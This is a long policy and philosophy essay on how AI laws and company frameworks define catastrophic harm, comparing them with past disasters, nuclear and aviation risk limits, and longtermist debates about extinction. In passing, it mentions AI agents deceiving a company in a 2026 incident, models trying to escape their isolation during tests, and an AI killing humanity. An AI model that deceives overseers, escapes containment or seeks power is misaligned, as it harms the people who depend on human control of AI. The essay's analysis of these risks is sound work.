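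The law does not ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also tell the state about certain incidents within 15 days, including any in which loss of control of a model injures even one person. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

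As first signed, New York's RAISE Act applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces this with California's definition, almost word for word, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

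The European Union's AI Act refers to "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act. The code names four systemic risks and asks companies to look for others. Signatories also promise to report any death linked to their models, normally within ten days.

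AI companies set much higher thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which the company has since rewritten, gave nearly the same figures as examples of the devastation it was meant to prevent.

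| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Money | Causes covered | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, evading control | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, other risks the company identifies | No |
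| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | No, but the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Deliberate misuse, or a model acting against its designers' intent | No |

Companies have to work with the legal definition as well as their own. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it announced that it was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger level (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

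### Where the numbers came from

California's legislators cited no past disaster to justify either of their thresholds. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no actual event. In July 2025 the draft set the number of people harmed at more than 100 and covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September the legislators had widened the definition by lowering the number to 50, but narrowed it by covering only a single incident. New York then adopted the same wording, so its figures have no firmer basis.

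The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a reason for the choice of the three causes in its September analysis. It asked whether AI adds danger beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines, and judged that each of the three once required an expert. The committee also used one historical precedent, the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about lung cancer, to argue that AI companies should disclose their risk assessments. The harm from tobacco would not count as catastrophic under the disclosure rules, because tobacco kills gradually and through ordinary use.

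OpenAI says it set its threshold high to make sure that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. It does not cite a past event for the figure either, but it does use precedent to distinguish between levels of capability. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing kind of danger, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI treats this lack of precedent as a reason for more caution, and requires safeguards at that level even while it is developing the model.

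The figures also imply an exchange rate between lives and money. California treats 50 casualties and $1 billion as equally serious, or $20 million per person. If OpenAI's figures mean at least 1,000 people and at least $100 billion, the rate is $100 million per person. The US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued preventing one death at about $13 million. Nobody seems to have chosen these ratios deliberately, but they affect which harms count as catastrophic. At $100 million per person, a company that used only the money test would overlook many attacks that killed thousands of people and did little economic damage.

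Fifty deaths is roughly the number caused by one airliner crash. The collision over the Potomac River near Washington in January 2025, for example, killed 67 people. An arbitrary threshold is easy enough to defend when its main effect is to make companies write reports, since setting it too low does little harm, but it would need a much better justification if crossing it forced a company to stop work.

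### Six disasters under California's definition

The table applies California's tests to six past events as if a frontier model had caused each one by evading human control. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Event | More than 50 killed or seriously injured? | More than $1 billion in property? | Single incident? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Probably | Yes | Probably |
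| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if one release started it | Probably |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |

Three Mile Island would qualify as a catastrophic harm only because of its financial losses. The clean-up cost slightly less than $1 billion, and the ruined reactor had cost roughly $700 million to build. If a court counted both as property damage, the total would be well over the financial threshold.

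Chernobyl shows why the law was right to count injuries. Only 30 people died within months, but doctors confirmed radiation sickness in 134, which is enough to meet the law's threshold without estimating later cancers. Bhopal easily meets the threshold for deaths but might not meet the one for property damage, because the gas did little damage to buildings and Union Carbide's $470 million settlement was mostly for deaths and injuries.

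The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the property damage and clean-up in New York at about $21.6 billion. Whether the four hijackings were a single incident is less clear. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two towers were separate losses, which would have doubled his insurance payment, and in 2004 two juries reached opposite answers for different groups of insurers. The attacks would count as catastrophic either way, since thousands died in the towers alone. But if a court treated each aircraft as a separate incident, the crash of United Flight 93, which killed 40 passengers and crew, would not count.

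Most of the economic loss from COVID-19 was lost income, which is not obviously property damage, so the pandemic would have to qualify on deaths. If one release had started it, even deaths two years later would arguably arise from a single incident. Leaded petrol fails the single-incident test because millions of drivers burned it over most of a century. It might have passed the July 2025 draft's version of the test, since selling a harmful product for decades is a course of conduct.

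California's definition therefore probably includes an accident with no proven deaths and excludes leaded petrol, which did far more harm. Legislators had a practical reason to accept this, because a developer can report an incident but would struggle to say when a slow harm had more than 50 victims or how much of the harm its model had caused. Incident reporting rules are sensible for sudden harms, but legislators need other laws to address slow ones.

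The test for causes excludes more than the table shows. Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant under human supervision misread a gauge and caused a poison gas leak that killed thousands of people nearby. The system would not have helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control. Its mistake would not be murder either; the Indian court that tried Bhopal's managers convicted them only of negligence. On a plain reading, the definition would not cover a disaster like Bhopal, the worst industrial accident in history, if an AI system caused it through such a mistake.

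The European approach is more flexible, because a systemic risk can build up slowly and come from a cause that nobody listed. It is also vaguer, so two companies could disagree about whether the same model posed such a risk. Three Mile Island would fall below OpenAI's thresholds for both deaths and cost, while the attacks of 11 September would meet the threshold for deaths. Leaded petrol is harder to classify under OpenAI's framework, because lead does lasting damage to a child's brain but governments could stop the exposure once they chose to.

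### Limits on probability

A severity threshold defines how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely. In California and New York, the only guidance on likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", so one developer might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people as material while another ignores it. Nuclear and aviation regulators also use a probability threshold, which is the highest acceptable chance of a given harm.

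| Regulator | Harm | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | An accident at one site that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an aim of 1 in 10 million |
| US and European aviation regulators | A catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour, for each kind of failure |

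In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal, in support of a broader policy, that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than a thousandth to a person's risk of dying in an accident. About one American in 2,000 died in accidents each year at the time, so the goal allowed an added risk of about one in 2 million a year. The commission set a similar goal for cancer. It chose the numbers by comparison with dangers that people already lived with.

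Aviation regulators based their number on past accidents, which California's legislators did not do. The reasoning behind it was as follows:

1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. New aircraft should do no worse.
3. An airliner might have about 100 different failures that could destroy it. Sharing the total equally allows each of them one chance in a billion per hour.

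The rules also forbid any design in which one failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is.

These limits have not always held. At least five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American goal. The comparison is rough, because one tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima and Chernobyl's design would not have met Western rules. A probability limit can also fail because engineers start from a wrong assumption, as happened in aviation with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing did not class the failure of a flight-control program on the plane as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. The program relied on one sensor at a time, and two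 crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

### Proposals for AI

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. Most have since defined these thresholds by what a model can do, as OpenAI does, without giving a probability of harm. In 2025 Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended setting the thresholds well below the point of danger, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. Stuart Russell has suggested requiring developers to show that the chance of causing extinction is below about one in 100 million a year.

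Some current estimates of the risk from AI are far above such limits. Evan Hubinger considers 10 per cent too low an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Even 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which is a thousand times the British limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people and also far exceeds the limit attributed to Arthur Compton in the 1940s.

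The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of AI well enough to compare them with a limit. Nuclear engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those rates to estimate the chance of a meltdown. AI developers have no such rates for how often a model will deceive its overseers or find a new way to attack a power grid. Without such data, a company that wanted to release a model could probably find an expert willing to estimate the risk at just under any limit.

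Aviation supports this objection more than people who cite the one-in-a-billion rule usually notice. To show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without one, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could establish the reliability of critical software at this level. Regulators require stricter methods of design, review and testing when a software error would be more dangerous, but they do not ask manufacturers to calculate the probability that the software contains a fatal error. AI models are software too, and their developers understand them much less well than flight-control programmers understand their code.

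In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung accept that risk estimates are too unreliable to determine directly whether a company may release a model. They propose that companies first settle how much risk is acceptable and then use that figure to choose capability thresholds, which they can test models against. For example, an official might start from the highest acceptable chance of a biological attack and work out how much help a model could give a novice without exceeding it. The estimate would still be rough, but outsiders could see the reasoning and dispute it.

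Nuclear history also suggests that regulators need not wait for good risk estimates before setting numerical safety goals. The first full study of the chance of an American reactor accident appeared in 1975. Reviewers found that it greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. The commission still adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, and the methods improved as plant owners used them. But reactor designs rarely changed, while an AI developer might replace a model before finishing a careful estimate of its risk.

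Another reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. If a company cannot show that its model meets the limit, that is a reason to wait. Regulators treat new reactors this way, and doing the same for AI would stop companies from benefiting from their own ignorance. Strictly applied to extinction, though, this rule would amount to a ban on the most capable models, because no current method could show that the chance is as low as one in 100 million. People who favour such a ban should argue for it openly instead of setting a limit that nobody can meet.

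Companies could start with a smaller problem, such as the chance that a model escapes from its test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the systems that isolate them from the internet. The company also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, which are standard in the British nuclear industry. Many failed attempts would help limit the estimated chance of escape, but less than the same number of independent attempts would, because copies of one model tend to try the same things.

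## Whether extinction should outrank past atrocities

California's law draws its line for a catastrophe at just over 50 casualties. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought a far more important line lay at the other end of the scale, between a disaster that leaves a few survivors and one that leaves none. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
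2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He said that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". With today's population of 8.3 billion, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second would kill 83 million more, so he was not just counting deaths.

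His reason was how long civilisation could last. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, the first 5,000 years would take up less than half a second. Survivors of the first war and their descendants could live through the rest of that day, but the second war would leave no survivors.

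Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the loss of future science, art and progress towards a just world.

The comparison assumes that the survivors recover, as Herman Kahn expected they would after a nuclear war. If 83 million people on a ruined planet could never rebuild, the first war would be almost as bad as the second by Parfit's reasoning.

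### The "mere ripples" passage

Nick Bostrom used a similar idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) to classify risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are the worst on both counts.

Bostrom then listed disasters that people have learned to live with, including Chernobyl, Bhopal, both world wars, smallpox and AIDS. He called them tragic for those affected, but wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He claimed that they had neither significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness nor determined the long-term fate of the species. He used the phrase again in a later essay for the IEET, a think tank he had co-founded.

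In context, the passage is about learning by trial and error, which made people better at handling fires, epidemics and accidents but will not work for a disaster that nobody survives. Bostrom also warned that a disaster is not acceptable just because humanity could recover from it. His example was a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, which he called extremely horrible, and he classed genocide as a terminal risk for the people it destroys.

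Even so, the classification has an uncomfortable result. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that neither the world wars nor the enslavement of a large part of the world would count as existential, because humanity as a whole survived them.

Bostrom's claim about humanity's fate is also doubtful given his own view of the atomic bomb. He calls the first atomic explosion the first human-made existential risk, and the United States built that bomb because of the Second World War. A war can therefore matter enormously to humanity's future even if most people survive it.

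### The expected-value argument

Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One will certainly save a million lives, and the other will reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. A planner can compare them by the number of lives each is expected to save.

Whether extinction should outrank past atrocities depends on whether people who have not yet been born count. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a steady population. The table uses his figure, which implies about 5 billion births per century.

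| Lives that the planner counts | Expected lives saved by reducing extinction risk | Programme that saves more |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,300 | The certain one, by 120 to 1 |
| Future people too, if humanity lasts 10 million years | 500 million | Reducing extinction risk, by 500 to 1 |
| Future people too, if every century carries a one-in-six chance of extinction | 33,000 | The certain one, by 30 to 1 |

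If the chance of extinction is one in six every century, as in the last row, humanity can expect to survive only about five more centuries after this one (5/6 ÷ 1/6). Preventing extinction now would then save a much shorter future. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection. To keep the enormous numbers, people who think the danger is high have to argue that humanity will be far safer once it gets through the present period.

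The argument also needs several premises about future people:

- Their lives would be good on the whole.
- A life counts equally whenever it takes place. If a planner discounted future lives by 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one 21,000th of a life today.
- Failing to bring a happy person into existence is a loss comparable to an existing person's death.

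The last premise is the most controversial. Many people would grieve for a friend who died but feel nothing about a stranger who was never conceived.

If the number of possible future lives is large enough, reducing the risk of extinction can outweigh any other consideration. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future with vast numbers of minds simulated on computers. He concluded that, even if such a future had only a 1 per cent chance of being possible, a minuscule reduction in existential risk could be worth more than a billion human lives. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of extinction, or even be sure that a given policy would reduce that chance rather than increase it.

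### Torres's objection and the replies

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, attacked this way of thinking in a short book and two essays in 2021. All three criticized longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Torres pointed out that Bostrom's "ripples" include the Second World War, including the Holocaust and the deaths of some 40 million civilians, and argued that a theory is badly wrong if it makes these events look minor.

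Torres also feared that people could use the theory to excuse terrible acts, and cited an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström. In it, intelligence officers tell a US president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. They don't know who or where the person is. Killing everyone in Germany would end about 84 million lives but, on Sagan's figure, save an expected 500 million, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might decide to do it.

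Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, replied that Torres had quoted selectively. Bostrom did write that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but he was describing what standard utilitarians should think. Elsewhere he called a recoverable collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence he suggested that people should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

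Balwit also argued that ranking one disaster above another does not belittle the lesser one, just as someone who campaigns against genocide is not indifferent to murder. She wrote that longtermists were deciding where a little extra money would do the most good, and were spending only about $200 million a year, compared with the roughly $60 billion the world spends on ice cream. She added that longtermists had themselves written about the danger of acting on tiny probabilities, and that Häggström supports longtermism despite his example.

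Haydn Belfield agreed with many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thought they did not apply to newer versions of longtermism, such as Toby Ord's. Those versions do not depend on simulated people or on utilitarianism, since people can also value the future out of duty to past generations. Belfield said the objection about killing innocent people applies to every theory that judges acts only by their results. He saw no need for mass surveillance, because the main dangers come from states and large companies.

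His most important reply was about probability. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought good policies might cut the risk by 1 to 10 per cent. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, a 1 per cent cut in that risk would save about 14 million expected lives among people alive today (8.3 billion × 1/6 × 0.01). That is more than the million lives the other programme saves for certain, even without counting future people. Ord's figure includes disasters that some people would survive, so 14 million is too high, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high.

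Torres replied to Balwit that the criticism was aimed at a theory, not at anyone's character. The words "unimaginably bad" have almost no effect on what Bostrom's theory implies, Torres wrote, while the priority it gives to existential risk has a large effect. Torres was not reassured that longtermists behave decently in practice, arguing that a theory implying that people should kill babies would be bad even if practical reasons always stopped its supporters from doing so.

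Torres also rejected the idea that people who never exist can lose anything. In one of Torres's examples, a runaway trolley will hit nobody if it stays on its track, but five possible people will never be born. Diverting it would allow those five births but kill one living person. Torres thought a theory that treats future lives as equal to present ones would approve of diverting the trolley, and took this as a reason to reject the theory.

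Torres suggested that Balwit had a conflict of interest because she was defending her boss. That is a reason to check her quotations, but it does not make them inaccurate. Balwit is right that Bostrom did not dismiss the suffering of past victims. But Torres is right that a sympathetic sentence does not change what the theory recommends when interests conflict, and a rule against killing innocent people protects them better than the good character of the theory's present supporters. Such a rule would forbid the attack on Germany but still allow spending to prevent extinction.

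Both sides could also agree that a larger possible loss in the future does not make what the perpetrators of the Holocaust chose to do any less wrong.

### Three positions on the ethics of extinction

Torres set out the dispute more systematically in 2025, starting from a distinction between going extinct and being extinct. Going extinct is the process, which may involve great suffering and billions of early deaths. Being extinct is the condition afterwards, when no people are left. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, but they disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would be a further loss.

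| Position | Is being extinct bad in itself? | If everyone freely chose to have no children | Effect of the final death in a global disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | No | Nothing bad about it, if nobody suffers | One more death |
| Further-loss view | Yes | Still a tragedy | The loss of the whole human future |
| Pro-extinctionist view | No, it is better than continuing to exist | An improvement | A terrible process ends in a better condition |

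Parfit and Bostrom argue for the further-loss view. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also held it, writing that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns offers an argument for the equivalence view. She argues that an act is wrong only if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people who will never exist cannot reject anything.

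David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist, holds that coming into existence always harms a person. He thinks people should stop having children but, like most others who share his conclusion, he rejects killing as a way to bring about extinction.

Torres mostly accepts the equivalence view but has some sympathy for the other views. The equivalence view does not justify complacency about AI, since an AI system that killed everyone would cause more deaths than any other disaster could. Torres adds that the last people alive might suffer in a way that victims of earlier disasters did not, because they would know that nobody would come after them.

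The positions differ in practice when somebody proposes a sacrifice to prevent extinction. In Häggström's case, a president who held the equivalence view would refuse the attack, because it would certainly kill about 84 million people to prevent 8,300 expected deaths. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, however, all three positions give strong reasons to prevent a violent extinction, and the disagreement about future people matters much less.

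Torres also found that people who want to avoid "human extinction" may want different things. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include a superintelligence. If an AI system killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation, some philosophers might say humanity in a broad sense had survived. Most people would not accept that as survival, so a law or treaty meant to prevent extinction should say it protects members of the human species.

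### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics object on practical grounds that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords gave policymakers a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds a complaint on behalf of poorer countries that wealthy people talk of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

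Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
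- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion after 2022, but ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives influenced policy long before anyone discussed extinction from AI, and those in other industries have usually downplayed risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

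Some of this evidence is out of date, since Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto. Swoboda and colleagues also cite steady or growing public interest in AI ethics. This shows that people did not stop paying attention to present harms, but those harms might have received more attention without the debate about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause.

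Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, appeals to the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per flight, while engineers estimated the risk at closer to 1 in 100. Price asks why people cannot worry about both kinds of AI risk.

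His rule is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as mere speculation. It doesn't settle how to divide a budget, and he acknowledges that time and money are limited. Some spending on present harms may also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could make other existential risks worse, and Kasirzadeh later made a similar argument about accumulating harms.

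### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

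The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

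The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
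| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

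The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true change in that experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. The third experiment was also larger, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in the second rated only one of each kind.

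These results are strong evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry to share out. They are weaker evidence about newspapers, charities and governments. Participants could give both dangers a high score, while an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Participants also answered after reading five short items, not after years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

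To find out, researchers would need to track government agencies' budgets and staff hours. They could compare how many discrimination or fraud cases involving AI each agency investigated before and after it started working on extreme risks. If an agency hired new people for the extra work, the number of cases might not change. If it moved engineers from checking hiring software to testing whether a model could escape, people whom the software had wrongly rejected would wait longer for an answer.

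## How the choice of precedent changes forecasts and policy

The precedents people use for AI suggest different remedies, largely because the disasters happened in different ways. The table compares the disasters by how quickly the harm came, whether anyone intended it, how far people could undo it and whether anyone had warned of it.

| Precedent | Speed | Intent | Reversibility | Prior warning | Remedy it suggests |
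|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Minutes for a city, years for a famine after a large war | Deliberate, though a false alarm could start a war | People rebuilt Hiroshima, but could not end a nuclear winter early | Physicists warned before the first use | Treaties, inspections, deterrence |
| Holocaust | Years | Deliberate | Europe's Jewish population has never recovered | Open persecution from 1933 | Legal bans, limits on what states record |
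| Industrial accidents | Minutes to days | None | Mostly local, but land can stay contaminated for decades | Engineers often knew of the flaw | Safety rules, containment, incident reports |
| Pandemics and laboratory escapes | Weeks to years | Usually none | Populations recover, but nobody can recall the virus | General warnings, rarely about the particular virus | Early isolation, limits on risky research |
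| Conquest | Months to decades | Conquest deliberate, most deaths not | Conquered states seldom regained power | Little | Unity among rivals, no reliance on the newcomer |
| Slow harms | Decades | None, though makers ignored warnings | People can stop the exposure but not undo past damage | Often decades ahead | Independent research, regulation |

These remedies can conflict. A government that thinks of AI as a nuclear bomb will want to hide the designs of its best systems from rivals, while one that has Chernobyl in mind will want developers to publish their failures, because secrecy helped to cause that accident. A precedent that fits AI poorly can still be useful, and Hatz counts it as a lesson to discover that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

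The choice of precedent also affects how likely people think a catastrophe is, because it determines which past cases they count.

### Catastrophes since 1500

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that stories are a bad way to predict disasters because most stories are too specific to be probable. He instead counted past cases by combining Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out industrial disasters, which killed far fewer people, and genocides, because war death tolls already include most of their victims.

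| Cause | Events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity | Events that killed at least 1% in under ten years |
|---|---|---|
| War | 33 | 5 |
| Famine | 28 | 8 |
| Epidemic | 15 | 4 |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 |
| Natural disaster | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 17 |

Eleven of the 17 worst events have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Steinhardt found that the frequency of these events falls roughly in proportion to their severity, so a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. If this pattern holds, an event that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity has a 0.2 per cent chance each year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years.

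The pattern can't hold for extinction. It would give a 0.02 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, which implies about 60 extinctions over the 300,000 years humans have existed. It also fails for smaller events. It implies that an event killing 0.1 per cent of humanity should happen every five years, but Steinhardt's list has one about every twelve.

The estimate also depends on the period used. Steinhardt counted 16 wars, famines and epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century but three in the second half, followed by COVID-19. He thinks better food production explains the fall in famines and may last, but the fall in major wars may not last. A forecaster who used only the years since 1950 would get a rate about a sixth of the rate for the previous 50 years.

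He sorted the main causes into three types: large natural events, self-replicating organisms whose victims have no defences, and organised groups of people seeking land, resources or power. Many catastrophes had several causes. For example, famine weakened Europeans before the Black Death. No new technology has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale by itself, which he accepts as a reason to worry less about AI. But AI can copy itself and might act in organised groups, so it shares features with two of the three types.

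The historical count gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe over 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points, so two-thirds of his total comes from his judgement about AI.

He also looked at extinctions of other species. The fossil record suggests that a species has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. At that rate, about 4 per cent of mammal species would have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, but about 34 per cent did. Human hunters were probably the main cause in Australia and North America. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce, but people could eat something else. AI does not yet fit this class well, because it still depends on people for chips and electricity.

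### Laplace's rule and nuclear war

Forecasters need another method for events that have never happened. Many use a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule first treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the record. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Laplace's example, which the philosopher John Norton recounts, was the sunrise. After 5,000 years of recorded history, or about 1.8 million sunrises, the rule gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow.

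The 81 years since 1945 have passed without a nuclear war, so the rule gives a chance of 1/83, or 1.2 per cent, for the next year. Counting the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one nuclear war in 82 years doubles the estimate to 2/84, or 2.4 per cent. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives good reasons to distrust any rate based on the 1945 attacks. The Second World War began before the bomb existed, and the United States could use it without fear of nuclear retaliation.

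Other researchers estimate the likelihood of each step that could lead to a war. Baum and colleagues describe a model by the engineer Martin Hellman of how a crisis like the one over Cuba could lead to nuclear war. Hellman estimated from the historical record that a dangerous event happens about 0.06 times a year and becomes a crisis a third of the time. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use, and the same range for escalation to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year.

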